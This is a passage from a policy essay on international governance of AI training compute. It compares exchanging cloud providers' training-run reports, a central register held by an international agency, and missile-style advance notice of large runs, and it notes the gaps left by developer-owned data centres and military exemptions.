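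The framework is a useful precedent because it extends the reporting duty to a young industry of technology companies that had never worked like banks. Cloud providers could presumably learn to fill in a standard form too. But thirteen years will have passed between the publication of the bank standard and the first exchange of crypto records. A compute standard that took as long to cover a new way of renting chips would be out of date for most of the time it was in use.

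### A yearly exchange is too slow

Suppose a developer divides a run of 4.5×10^26 FLOP equally among data centres in countries A, B and C. Each part is 1.5×10^26 FLOP, which this time is above the reporting threshold of 10^26, so all three authorities receive a report. With 30,000 chips in each country, the run takes 145 days. If it starts on 1 January 2026, it ends in late May. If the authorities followed the tax calendar, they would send their 2026 reports abroad in September 2027, sixteen months after the model was finished.

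Tax offices can tolerate such delays because they assess income by the year and can collect unpaid tax later, with interest. An authority that wanted to examine a model before its release could not wait that long. The reports might still help it punish a developer for concealing a run, and the Danish results suggest that the prospect of punishment would have some deterrent effect.

A compute version need not copy the tax calendar, however. Authorities would have few reports to send, so they could exchange them monthly or as they came in. Even then, how early other countries learned of a run would depend on when the provider had to report it. In the example, each part passes 10^26 FLOP on about day 97. If the provider has 15 days to report, as the US Department of Commerce proposed in 2024, its own authority might hear on day 112, with 33 days of training left. With a monthly exchange, other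 countries might not hear until training was almost over. They would learn of the run near its start only if the provider had to report when the customer signed the contract, based on the amount of compute ordered.

### Which country should receive the report

A bank record has an obvious destination, the country where the account holder lives, because that country may be losing tax. That country doesn't need information about anyone else's residents. If a Dane has accounts in Switzerland, Singapore and Jersey, the Danish tax office receives all three records and can combine them. For that one purpose, direct exchange between countries works as well as a central database.

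A training-run report could go to several places. Suppose that the developer's parent company is in country D and that the contracts in A, B and C are signed by subsidiaries registered in E, F and G:

| Report goes to | Who receives it | Who can add up the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's country | E, F and G, one report each | Nobody |
| The ultimate parent's country | D, all three reports | D |
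| Every country connected with that contract | A, E and D the first; B, F and D the second; C, G and D the third | D |
| Every participating country | All of them, all three reports | All of them |

Copying the bank standard word for word would produce the result in the first row. An AI developer's subsidiary does ordinary business, so it would normally count as an active company, and the provider would not have to look for its owners. The authorities in E, F and G would each see a run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP, a third of the true size. A compute standard would therefore need the opposite rule, requiring providers above all to establish who owns active companies.

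Sending reports to the parent's country solves the problem if D takes part, the providers have identified the parent correctly, and D wants to know. Some governments surely would want to know, especially those that regulate their own developers and worry about runs moved abroad to avoid the rules. But D may not, because it is proud of its developer or paid for the run. A, B and C host the chips and could switch them off, yet none of them would learn that the job in its data centre was part of a larger training run.

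This rule might suit other governments badly, as US export controls show. Washington's new licence requirement limits what Chinese-owned companies can train in data centres abroad. If such a company rented chips in Malaysia, a rule based on the parent's country would send the report to Beijing, not Washington. An AI company and its home government may be partners, whereas an account holder and the home tax authority usually have opposing interests.

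Adding every country connected with the contract would hardly help. A has no connection with the contracts in B and C, so it would still see only its own part. D might not see everything either. If two companies with parents in different countries trained a model together, each parent's country would receive only its own company's share. A developer could scatter the reports further by using front companies with no visible link to it.

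The last row of the table is the only one in which anyone other than D gets the total, and it requires sending every customer's report to every participating government. With 30 participants, each report would have 29 foreign recipients, and its secrets would be only as safe as they are with the least secure recipient. If states activated their exchange relationships one by one, as they do in tax, they would also be unlikely to accept every other participant as a recipient.

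The bank standard has a similar limit. Parrinello points out that only the two countries involved see each exchange, and that ownership information remains scattered among banks, company registers and authorities. He proposes a shared asset registry, first for regions and eventually for the world. For split runs, the equivalent would be a single body that receives a copy of every report, so that it could add up the parts without every government holding all the reports.

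## A central register held by an international agency

An international agency would keep a central register of all the reports that national authorities passed on to it. The main advantage is that the agency could find patterns in the reports that nobody had thought to look for.

Suppose a developer rents chips in countries A, B and C through three front companies with different names, directors and addresses. Each country's authority receives a report about what looks like an ordinary customer. None of them has reason to send a request abroad, and automatic exchange would send each report to a different home country. An analyst with all three reports might notice that the customers used the same model of chip, started in the same week and finished on the same day.

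National authorities that see only their own reports would miss most of the possible comparisons between reports. As a rough illustration, if 30 authorities each receive ten reports a year, the 300 reports form 44,850 possible pairs. Only 1,350 of these, or 3%, consist of two reports from the same country. Comparing the other 97% requires access to reports from two countries.

Old reports would also stay useful. If an investigation revealed years later that a company was a front, the agency could search all the reports it had received for similar customers. Without a register, investigators would have to ask 30 authorities to search their own files.

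The agency would miss any run whose parts all stayed below the reporting threshold. It would also find some coincidental matches, since unrelated developers may start training at about the same time when a new generation of chips comes out.

### What the proposed agencies would receive

None of the main proposals for an international AI agency would give it exactly this collection of reports. The most common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and their computing clusters meet them, and help countries share the benefits of AI.

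Belfield's plan includes usage reports from data centres as part of the national rules that Belfield expects to come first. Auditors of the largest data centres, rather than the agency, would receive detailed, anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. In one version, the auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

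The agency would begin by comparing companies' publications with regulations and independent findings, and would later try out remote monitoring and audits of data centres. Governments could also share limited, aggregated information about cloud computing jobs. These figures might show that providers in country B had sold far more compute than the year before, but not who bought it, so nobody could use them to match the three front companies.

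Other proposals would track the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that manufacturers tell an international body how many advanced AI chips they make and who buys them. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and a central database would record its owner, its declared use and every later transfer. Belfield also favours a chip register and thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

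A register of owners doesn't show who is training a model. If Amazon rents 50,000 of its chips to a developer for four months, Amazon still owns every chip. The agency would also have to record rentals, which change far more often than ownership. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise that a training run split across separate clusters may be hard to detect unless somebody links usage across them.

*What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, by the Centre for Future Generations and several other research organisations, lists oversight of compute providers among five areas where international coordination has clear advantages. It lists chip distribution among the areas where the benefits are lower or mixed. On that view, governments should put more effort into pooling what providers know about their customers than into tracking chips around the world.

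The closest proposal to a full register is the draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the Californian threshold, and set up a "Coalition Technical Body" to receive declarations from states.

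Each state would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have to submit a register of these clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

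States would also report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, with all the code and data and an estimate of the total operations. The reports would not have to include the customer's owners or payment details, though the technical body could ask for further documents. The body would therefore learn much more about the computation than the US Department of Commerce proposed to collect in 2024, but possibly less about the customer.

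Such a low threshold would make it very hard to hide a large run by splitting it. A developer would have to divide a run of 10^26 FLOP into at least 10,000 parts to keep each at or below 10^22. But the agency would also receive far more reports, because 16 H100 chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, according to Scher and colleagues. It would have to pick out the suspicious cases from many small, harmless ones, as financial intelligence units do.

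A register of either kind contains only what states have declared. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, addresses how to check whether such declarations are true. It assumes that developers will be able to train large models across several data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking as well as large ones. States would install special verification hardware in their data centres and build a separate data centre, inspected by all sides, to run computations on confidential data without revealing it. This would produce evidence that a state was following the agreed rules, and need not produce a collection of reports that name customers.

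Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Until then, an agency would have to trust the reports or send people to check them. Scher and colleagues propose sending inspectors, who would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

An agency might also work without any information about individual companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would check whether a country's rules and oversight met minimum standards, while the national regulator dealt with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and might refuse to sell chips to those countries.

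The organisation would therefore need evidence about how a regulator works, but not a copy of every report the regulator receives. Trager and colleagues consider this an advantage, because countries with leading AI companies could keep those companies' secrets at home. But they also suggest that the organisation could monitor companies on behalf of countries that lack their own experts, in which case it would presumably hold some records on individual companies.

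Certification alone would not reveal a split run, however good the regulators in A, B and C were. But the organisation could make answering other regulators' searches a condition of certification. A country that neglected this duty, as most EU member states neglected their duty to forward bank reports, would risk losing access to markets and chips.

### A register, an index or a network

The agency could tell authorities that they have a customer in common without holding whole reports. It could keep an index that records only which country's authority has a file on a given customer, while the file itself stays in that country. Authorities could also search one another's files over a shared network, without a central register, as European financial intelligence units do with their hit/no-hit tool.

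| | Full central register | Central index | Network with no centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can search | Agency staff, in every field of every report; states as far as the rules allow | Any authority, by customer | Any authority, by sending a query to the others |
| Who can refuse | A state, by not filing a report; nobody once the agency has it | The authority with the file, but only after the index has shown that the file exists | Every authority, each time |
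| What one breach exposes | Every report from every country | Which customers have files, and in which countries | One country's reports, and whatever others have sent it |
| How late or missing reports come to light | The agency compares each country's filings with a calendar | The agency does the same for index entries, but can't tell whether the files are complete | Only if another authority happens to notice |
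| What a small state must do | Send its reports to one place | Send entries, store the reports and answer requests | Store the reports, run a search service and answer everyone's queries |

An index would work well if a developer used its own name in all three countries. A's authority would look up its customer, learn that B and C had files on it, and ask for them. For the three front companies, though, the index would contain three unrelated names. The agency could ask for more in each entry, such as the chip model, the month and the approximate size of the run, and then search for similarities. But a thief would also get every extra detail, and an index with half a dozen of them would effectively be a register.

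The full register is worth its extra risk only if developers use front companies and the reports contain enough information to link those companies. If a developer rents computing power under its own name in several countries and relies on nobody adding up the total, an index would work almost as well and expose much less information.

The index's search log is sensitive, though. If American officials look up an obscure company that rents chips in Malaysia, anyone who can read the log learns of their interest. States might hesitate to search for the customers that worry them most, unless the agency could match names without learning them.

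The right to refuse also affects what goes into a system. In a network, a state can decide case by case whether to answer, but with a register it has to decide when it files a report, before it knows who will search for it or why. A cautious government would probably make wide use of any national security exception, which might leave the register less complete than an index to which the same government was willing to contribute.

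The agency can easily detect late filing if it requires a return from every authority each month, even when there is nothing to report. Monthly returns would not reveal a run that a provider had never reported to its authority. To catch that, the agency would need a second source, which could be a register of clusters like the one in the draft treaty. Suppose the register shows 30,000 chips at one site. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, these can perform about 3.1×10^25 FLOP in 30 days, or 1.9×10^26 in six months. If nobody reports a training run there in six months, the agency would know which data centre to ask about, though the chips may have been answering requests from the public.

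A central register would be the least work for small states. A country with one large data centre might have only two or three reports a year to send. In a network of 30 authorities, it would also have to run a secure search service and handle queries from the 29 others. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect that countries with limited regulatory capacity may need international funding or technical help just to verify records of chips. An agency with its own analysts would spare them most of the expense, but they would have to accept whatever it did with their reports.

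### Who would control the searches and alerts

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives control to an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. It also sets the budget and approves inspections at short notice. Council decisions need the consent of all members, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body.

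Suppose the staff discovered that an American developer had split a run between A, B and C, and proposed to warn all three. If the warning counted as a decision, the United States could veto it. China would probably find out anyway, because under the draft the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both powers so that they can make their own checks. The same clause does not provide for sharing it with A, B or C, even though the chips are on their territory.

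Trager and colleagues propose a broader board that would include technical experts and representatives of civil society and of states with and without leading AI companies. Such a board would make it harder for one or two governments to suppress a warning. But Trager and colleagues caution that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to get at the technology of leading AI companies. This danger is greater if board members can read the reports than if they only supervise the people who do.

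The agency could reduce the scope for interference by automating the routine work. Its computers would run a fixed set of searches on each new report and simultaneously alert the authorities of every country where the chips were located to any match. Neither the Director-General nor a council member could then delay the alert. The council would still choose the searches, and could remove one that kept flagging companies from its members' countries. Staff would also need a way to add a search quickly when developers changed their methods. The draft treaty's rule for urgent changes to its thresholds might suit this purpose. It lets the Director-General make a change immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

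Automatic alerts would sometimes flag innocent customers. A human reviewer could dismiss the obvious mistakes, but could also suppress a genuine match. One compromise would be to let the reviewer delay an alert for a few days if they give a written reason.

Requests from governments are harder to control. Under exchange on request, the authority that holds the records can judge whether a government is only spying on a foreign competitor. With a register, only the agency's staff would judge this, and some of them might have come from the ministry making the request. Other members could check for abuse by inspecting the search log, but the log would reveal which companies each government was watching. A small group of auditors might inspect the log on the members' behalf, under secrecy rules like those that bind staff at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies.

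### Whether the United States and China would take part

Belfield thought in 2024 that an International AI Agency would more likely consist of the United States and its allies, without China. The reasons were general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and fear of Chinese espionage. Countries would have an incentive to join because members would sell advanced chips only to those that met the agency's standards. This could persuade a small state that wanted a data centre, but it would do little to persuade the United States, which already has much influence over who gets the chips. China might gain a way to have the export controls relaxed, but only by letting others check its compliance.

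The United States and China have talked about AI more often in 2026, but they have not come close to sharing records. After their May summit in Beijing, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* notes that Washington had issued no matching statement, and says the talks will probably be vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September the two sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Governments would use that channel to disclose problems as they arise, whereas a register would require them to disclose every month how much compute their best companies were using.

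In late November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). That month, the US Department of Commerce also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

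Most analysts don't expect more than this for now. Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible at present, and suggests that each country reduce the risks separately for its own security. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* envisages mutual understandings short of formal commitments. Its example is the 2024 declaration by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made the declaration conditional on the other's compliance. A commentary on the May summit from Fudan University in Shanghai is more hopeful about the long term, but it too values continued dialogue over immediate breakthroughs.

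The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to the whole approach on the grounds that arms control counts and limits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its inputs, including compute. It also argues that China benefits if others slow down, because it is behind in several critical areas. The first objection is only partly relevant to a register, which would count training runs without limiting them. But if the United States and China are competing over compute, each would want to see the other's entries in the register and hide its own.

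American and Chinese researchers are nevertheless working together on the technical problems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn the aims of AI governance into specific claims that another country can check. A training-run report could be one such claim, since it gives a definite amount of compute and dates. The paper discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Shih and colleagues consider some of these methods more mature than others, and want more research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries could accept.

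The same day, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a much more urgent timetable. A register that includes both the United States and China seems very unlikely within a year. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and propose working towards the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

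A smaller group of countries could start without either power. They could require reports from every data centre on their territory, including those that belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but they would miss any run in the United States. The United States could later join by contributing only index entries and keeping its reports at home. The agency could then tell the other members that one of their customers also had a file in Washington, and the American authority would decide whether to release it. But if one of the three front companies rented its chips in the United States, the agency would have only its name and could not link it to the other two.

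## Advance notice of large training runs, as with missile launches

Governments that refuse to put even an index entry into a shared system might still agree to announce very large training runs before they start. Each would send the others a short message with the dates, the rough size of the run and the country where the chips are. They would not have to share customer files or build a database.

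The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do this for missile launches in 1988. Russia and the United States still do it, although the last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals has expired. Governments that are competing over AI might accept a similar exchange because it would leave them free to train whatever they liked. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls reciprocal warning between the United States and China a weaker bargain than a cap on AI capabilities, but still a useful one, because it can make surprise less costly without holding either side back. (Daley's version would also monitor the declared runs, which a bare notice does not.)

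The practical benefit of advance notice is time to prepare. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, points out that governments used to learn of a powerful new model from the company's announcement, which left them rushing to respond and could have led them to overreact. With some warning, testers can set aside staff, and cybersecurity agencies, police and schools can get ready. Belfield was discussing notice to the public and the developer's home government. A foreign government probably couldn't test the model before its release, but it could prepare its own defences.

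### What the missile notices contain

On radar, a missile test can look like the start of an attack, and the officers watching have only minutes to decide which it is. In 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). With advance notice, the other side knows what to expect.

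The two superpowers reached the 1988 agreement in small steps. From 1971, each had to announce launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. From 1972, they also had to warn ships and aircraft of danger zones at sea, but they did not have to say that the danger was a missile. President Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches in 1982, and the idea became part of talks on a treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals. In May 1988 the two countries signed it as a separate agreement, three years before they finished the treaty.

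The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* is a short text that requires each side to give notice at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must state the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a launch from a submarine, the notice need only give the sea or the quarter of the ocean as the launch area, which avoids revealing the submarine's position. The sender decides how large an impact area to declare, and does not have to name the type of missile or explain the launch. A notice remains valid for four days, so a short delay requires no new message. The agreement has no end date, but either side can withdraw on 12 months' notice.

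The messages travel between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in Washington and one in Moscow, which the governments had agreed to set up in 1987. Translators and experts staff them. Three later arrangements follow the same idea with different terms:

| | US–Soviet, 1988 | Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Russia–China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km, fired roughly towards the other country; space rockets |
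| When notice is due | At least 24 hours before | As early as possible, with no fixed deadline | At least 72 hours before a five-day launch window | Between 30 days and 24 hours before |
| Main contents | Date, launch area, impact area | General class of missile or rocket, launch window, launch area, direction | Planned test and its launch window | Category, date and time, launch area; impact area for missiles, direction for space rockets |
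| Term | Unlimited | Unlimited, but not legally binding | Five years, renewed automatically | Extended to 16 December 2030 |

The Hague Code is the only launch-notification agreement open to every country. Each year, its members also declare their missile policies and the previous year's launches, and they post everything on an online platform that Austria manages, according to nonproliferation.eu.

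India and Pakistan send their notices through foreign ministries and embassies. They also agreed not to test within 40 km of their border or let a missile land within 75 km of it. Their agreement does not cover cruise missiles. In March 2022, India accidentally fired one that crashed more than 100 km inside Pakistan, and acknowledged it publicly only two days later. India could not have given advance notice of an accident, but it also did not use the hotlines between the two countries.

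Russia and China also confirm each launch within 48 hours. Unusually, their agreement now allows each side to leave two launches a year unannounced.

### The joint centre that never opened

Washington and Moscow once tried to go much further. In 1998, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to share what their countries' early-warning systems detected, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have worked there together around the clock. They would have shared data on launches of the two countries' long-range missiles first, and later on shorter-range missiles and other countries' launches. A second agreement, in December 2000, added notices before and after nearly all larger missile launches and every space launch.

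Neither agreement took effect. Talks on carrying them out stalled in 2001, when the new US president, George W. Bush, gave missile defence priority. The governments also disagreed about funding, taxes and liability. Russia then refused to start the wider notices while the United States was building missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks on the centre resumed under Barack Obama, but the two sides abandoned the effort after Russia violated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

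Alberque and colleagues conclude from this history that narrow, clearly defined notices last, while broader and more intrusive systems often fail. They also find that agreements between two countries last longer than those among many. The evidence is only a handful of cases, and the quarrel over missile defence might have stopped any new project between the two countries. Still, they kept exchanging the simple notices throughout. A notice needs only a sender and a reader, whereas the joint centre needed a building, a budget, shared staff and liability rules, as a central register of training-run reports would.

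### Who still sends notices in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports. Cooperation under it had largely ended in 2023, when Russia stopped implementing the treaty in February and the United States, from June, stopped telling Russia where American missiles were. Even then, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Ryabkov said Moscow would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, China Daily reported.

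Russia's foreign ministry confirmed in August 2026 that it still exchanged notices with Washington, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). Alberque and colleagues know of no interruption since 1988, but most details of compliance are secret. Their judgement rests largely on official statements and on neither side having accused the other of a breach. Russia notified the United States before it fired its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in 2024. Although this was an attack on a third country rather than a test, the notice could still help Washington avoid mistaking it for the start of a larger attack.

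The Hague Code has a patchier record. The United States did not begin sending notices under it until 2010. Russia began in 2004 but stopped in 2008, partly because the Americans weren't taking part. Outsiders can't check who complies today because members share the notices only with each other. The Code has 145 members, but China, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran have not joined. India and Pakistan each complain that the other has failed to announce some launches.

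China is the holdout most relevant to AI. In 2024 it notified the United States and at least four other countries of an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific. On 6 July 2026 it fired what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile there, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received notice, but the US State Department complained that it came only a few hours before the launch and lacked detail. In August, 41 countries called for at least 24 hours' notice. China's ambassador dismissed the call as political and said China's earlier notices had been voluntary and did not bind it, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026).

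The presidents of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps for doing so (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). On this record, Beijing seems more likely to announce occasional training runs when it suits it than to accept a duty to announce them all.

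### A model notice for a training run

Belfield lists what a developer could disclose before training: the expected dates and amount of compute, the training data, the capabilities and risks it expects, and how it will watch for surprises along the way. The list continues with the location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster, the security measures, and the people who will test the model. Most of this would be far too revealing to send to a rival state. A notice between governments could keep the dates and the compute, reduce the location to a country, and leave out the rest:

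| Field | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 March 2027 | Valid for 14 days; a longer delay requires a new notice |
| Expected end | June 2027 | Month only |
| Compute band | 3×10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | Total for all stages of training, in bands fixed in advance |
| Host country | Country A | Every country that supplies chips for the run, but no data centre or cloud provider |
| Responsible authority | The authority of country D, the developer's home, with a contact on duty at all hours | Answers questions; need not name the developer |

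Twenty-four hours would be too short, because the notice is meant to give other governments time to prepare, whereas notice of a missile launch is meant to reassure radar crews. There is a precedent for fourteen days in a 1989 agreement under which Washington and Moscow give each other that much notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise a year. An exercise is more like a training run than a launch is, since both last for some time. A second message at the end of the run could confirm the final date and band, much as Russia and China confirm their launches.

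Belfield expects companies to object that disclosing dates and compute would help competitors guess their costs and release plans. Reporting in broad bands reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A competitor could work out from the example above, using the chip speed assumed in earlier sections, that the cluster has between 70,000 and 315,000 chips. That is a wide range, but if country A has only one cluster of that size, the notice also reveals where the run will take place.

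The developer's home state should send the notice even if the chips are abroad. The agreement between Russia and China has a similar rule for launches from other countries' territory. If the countries hosting the chips sent the notices instead, a run split among three of them might produce three small announcements or none. But the home state can announce only what it knows. The European Commission would often know early enough because of the AI Act's notification duty, but the United States has had no equivalent duty since January 2025.

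### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Satellites and radar can detect a large missile launch, so the other side will usually know if a country has launched one without giving notice. A training run is much easier to hide. Daley observes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, but that finding out how operators have used the chips requires logs. Belfield thinks the locations of the largest runs will become increasingly obvious, because a gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training a leading model. If so, a foreign government would know which sites to watch, but not when a run had begun. It would also learn little about a run spread over several smaller sites, if developers can train that way.

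A country also gains less from announcing a training run than from announcing a missile launch. A country that test-fires a missile without warning risks nuclear retaliation, so the notice protects the sender as much as the recipient. An unannounced training run is unlikely to provoke a missile strike. Daley accepts that if a lead in AI could give a country a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader would have no incentive to take part. This seems to me the proposal's most serious weakness, because other governments most need to hear about the runs whose sponsors expect to pull ahead.

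A training notice is also less reassuring than a launch notice. A launch notice shows that an alarming signal comes from a routine test, whereas a government learns from a training notice that its rival may have a stronger model in four months. The government might respond by speeding up its own work, just as Belfield expects companies to worry that competitors will try to beat their dates. A notice could also put foreign intelligence services on alert, and Alberque and colleagues suggest that fear of this may be one reason China has avoided a launch agreement with the United States. But governments already act on rumours about each other's progress, and an official figure might show that a rival is less far ahead than they feared.

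A missile launch happens at a definite moment, but training has several stages. A developer typically runs small experiments, then a long computation on general data, then further training to make the model useful. It may also restart after a failure or return to an older model. A notice rule would therefore need to define when a training run starts, for example as the first day of the computation that the developer expects to take the model's total above the threshold.

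Even then, the developer may not know the final size. Belfield stresses that results during training can surprise everyone. A developer with 30,000 chips might plan a run of 8×10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26, and finish it after 77 days. If good results led it to continue, it would cross the threshold 19 days later, leaving time for a 14-day notice. With 100,000 chips, it would cross in less than six days. The rule should therefore require an immediate notice once the developer decides to extend a run, and another if the run moves into a higher band.

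Exceptions would also weaken a notice system for training runs more than one for missile launches. Russia and China can each tolerate two launches a year without notice from the other because both test many missiles. A country may start only a few of the largest training runs in a year, so the same allowance could exempt every important run.

Notices could make large runs less of a surprise and give officials a reason to stay in touch. Washington and Moscow came to use their risk reduction centres for most of their other arms-control messages. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could carry training notices with little extra effort. However, China's record with such channels is mixed. It has left many American calls unanswered, and in August 2022 it broke off most defence contacts for more than a year.

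Notices could not reveal an undeclared run or show whether a declared one was described truthfully. They would be more useful alongside training-run reports. If a cloud provider in country A reported a run of 4×10^26 FLOP by a developer from country D, and D had sent no notice, A's authority would know which government to ask about it. Other countries would have neither the report nor the notice, so they would not know that anything was missing.

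## The case against pooling

All four designs rely on reports from cloud providers, but some of the largest training runs don't involve one. For example, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates who owns and uses AI chips, Google DeepMind presumably works mostly on chips owned by its parent company. If only cloud providers had to report, Google would have to tell the government about Anthropic, which rents chips from it, but not about its own AI lab.

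### Developers' own data centres

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud providers, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
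| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud providers, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The three developers that mainly use their parent companies' chips account for roughly half the total. Their share is over a third even if their true figures are at the bottom of the ranges and the other two developers' figures are at the top.

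The amount of training that cloud providers' reports miss may grow, because Anthropic wants to depend less on those providers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the prospectus that the company published in October before selling shares to the public. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will lease data centres from partners who supply the land, power and buildings. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, and Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its spending on compute. Some sites will serve Anthropic alone, including those that a venture owned by the investors Macquarie and GIC will build and operate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres*.

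AI developers will keep renting from cloud providers for some time, though. In *紧跟OpenAI！Anthropic拟签1吉瓦算力租约，中期目标剑指10吉瓦*, a June 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 董 reported that Anthropic's direct leases would stay far smaller than its cloud contracts for the foreseeable future. A cloud provider can also run a data centre for a single customer. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 of the company's own chips at the end of 2025, apparently all or nearly all for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon could report on that campus as easily as on any other.

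The obvious reply is to extend the reporting duty to anyone who controls a large cluster. This would involve few companies. Research cited in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that only about a dozen own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across several sites. The revoked US executive order also provides a precedent. It required companies to report the location of any cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to 100,000 chips of the kind in the earlier examples.

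An extended duty would close most of the gap, but some of the reports would lack independent confirmation. Amazon's report on Anthropic gives the regulator a figure from a second company, while Google's report on Google DeepMind gives it only Google's own figure. A data center's landlord could provide a partial check, because it knows how much electricity its tenant used even if it has no record of what the chips did.

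The rule would also have to deal with compute that is rented more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again to its own customers. If both companies reported the same chips, an agency that added up the reports would count the training run twice. It could avoid this only if each report identified the data centre, which is not on the Commerce Department's list.

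### Military and intelligence work

Even if the reporting duty extended to owners, runs covered by the national security exemption that states would demand would go unreported. The EU's AI Act already excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Defenders of pooling can reply that most of the world's AI chips still belong to companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If a company trains a general model for sale and an army later adapts it, the pool would still contain a report on the original run. A treaty could also limit the damage from the exemption by requiring governments to claim it separately for each run. The agency would then at least know how often each country claimed it, and could ask why if the number suddenly rose.

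This is only a partial answer, because a government could rent Amazon's chips for a secret project, so the share of chips in private hands doesn't show how much of the work is commercial. A government willing to hide a military run may also not admit to claiming an exemption. A pool would probably be a reasonable record of commercial training but a poor record of everything else. It would still help a regulator worried about companies avoiding its rules, but would do little for a government concerned about another country's army.

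### Checking whether a report is true

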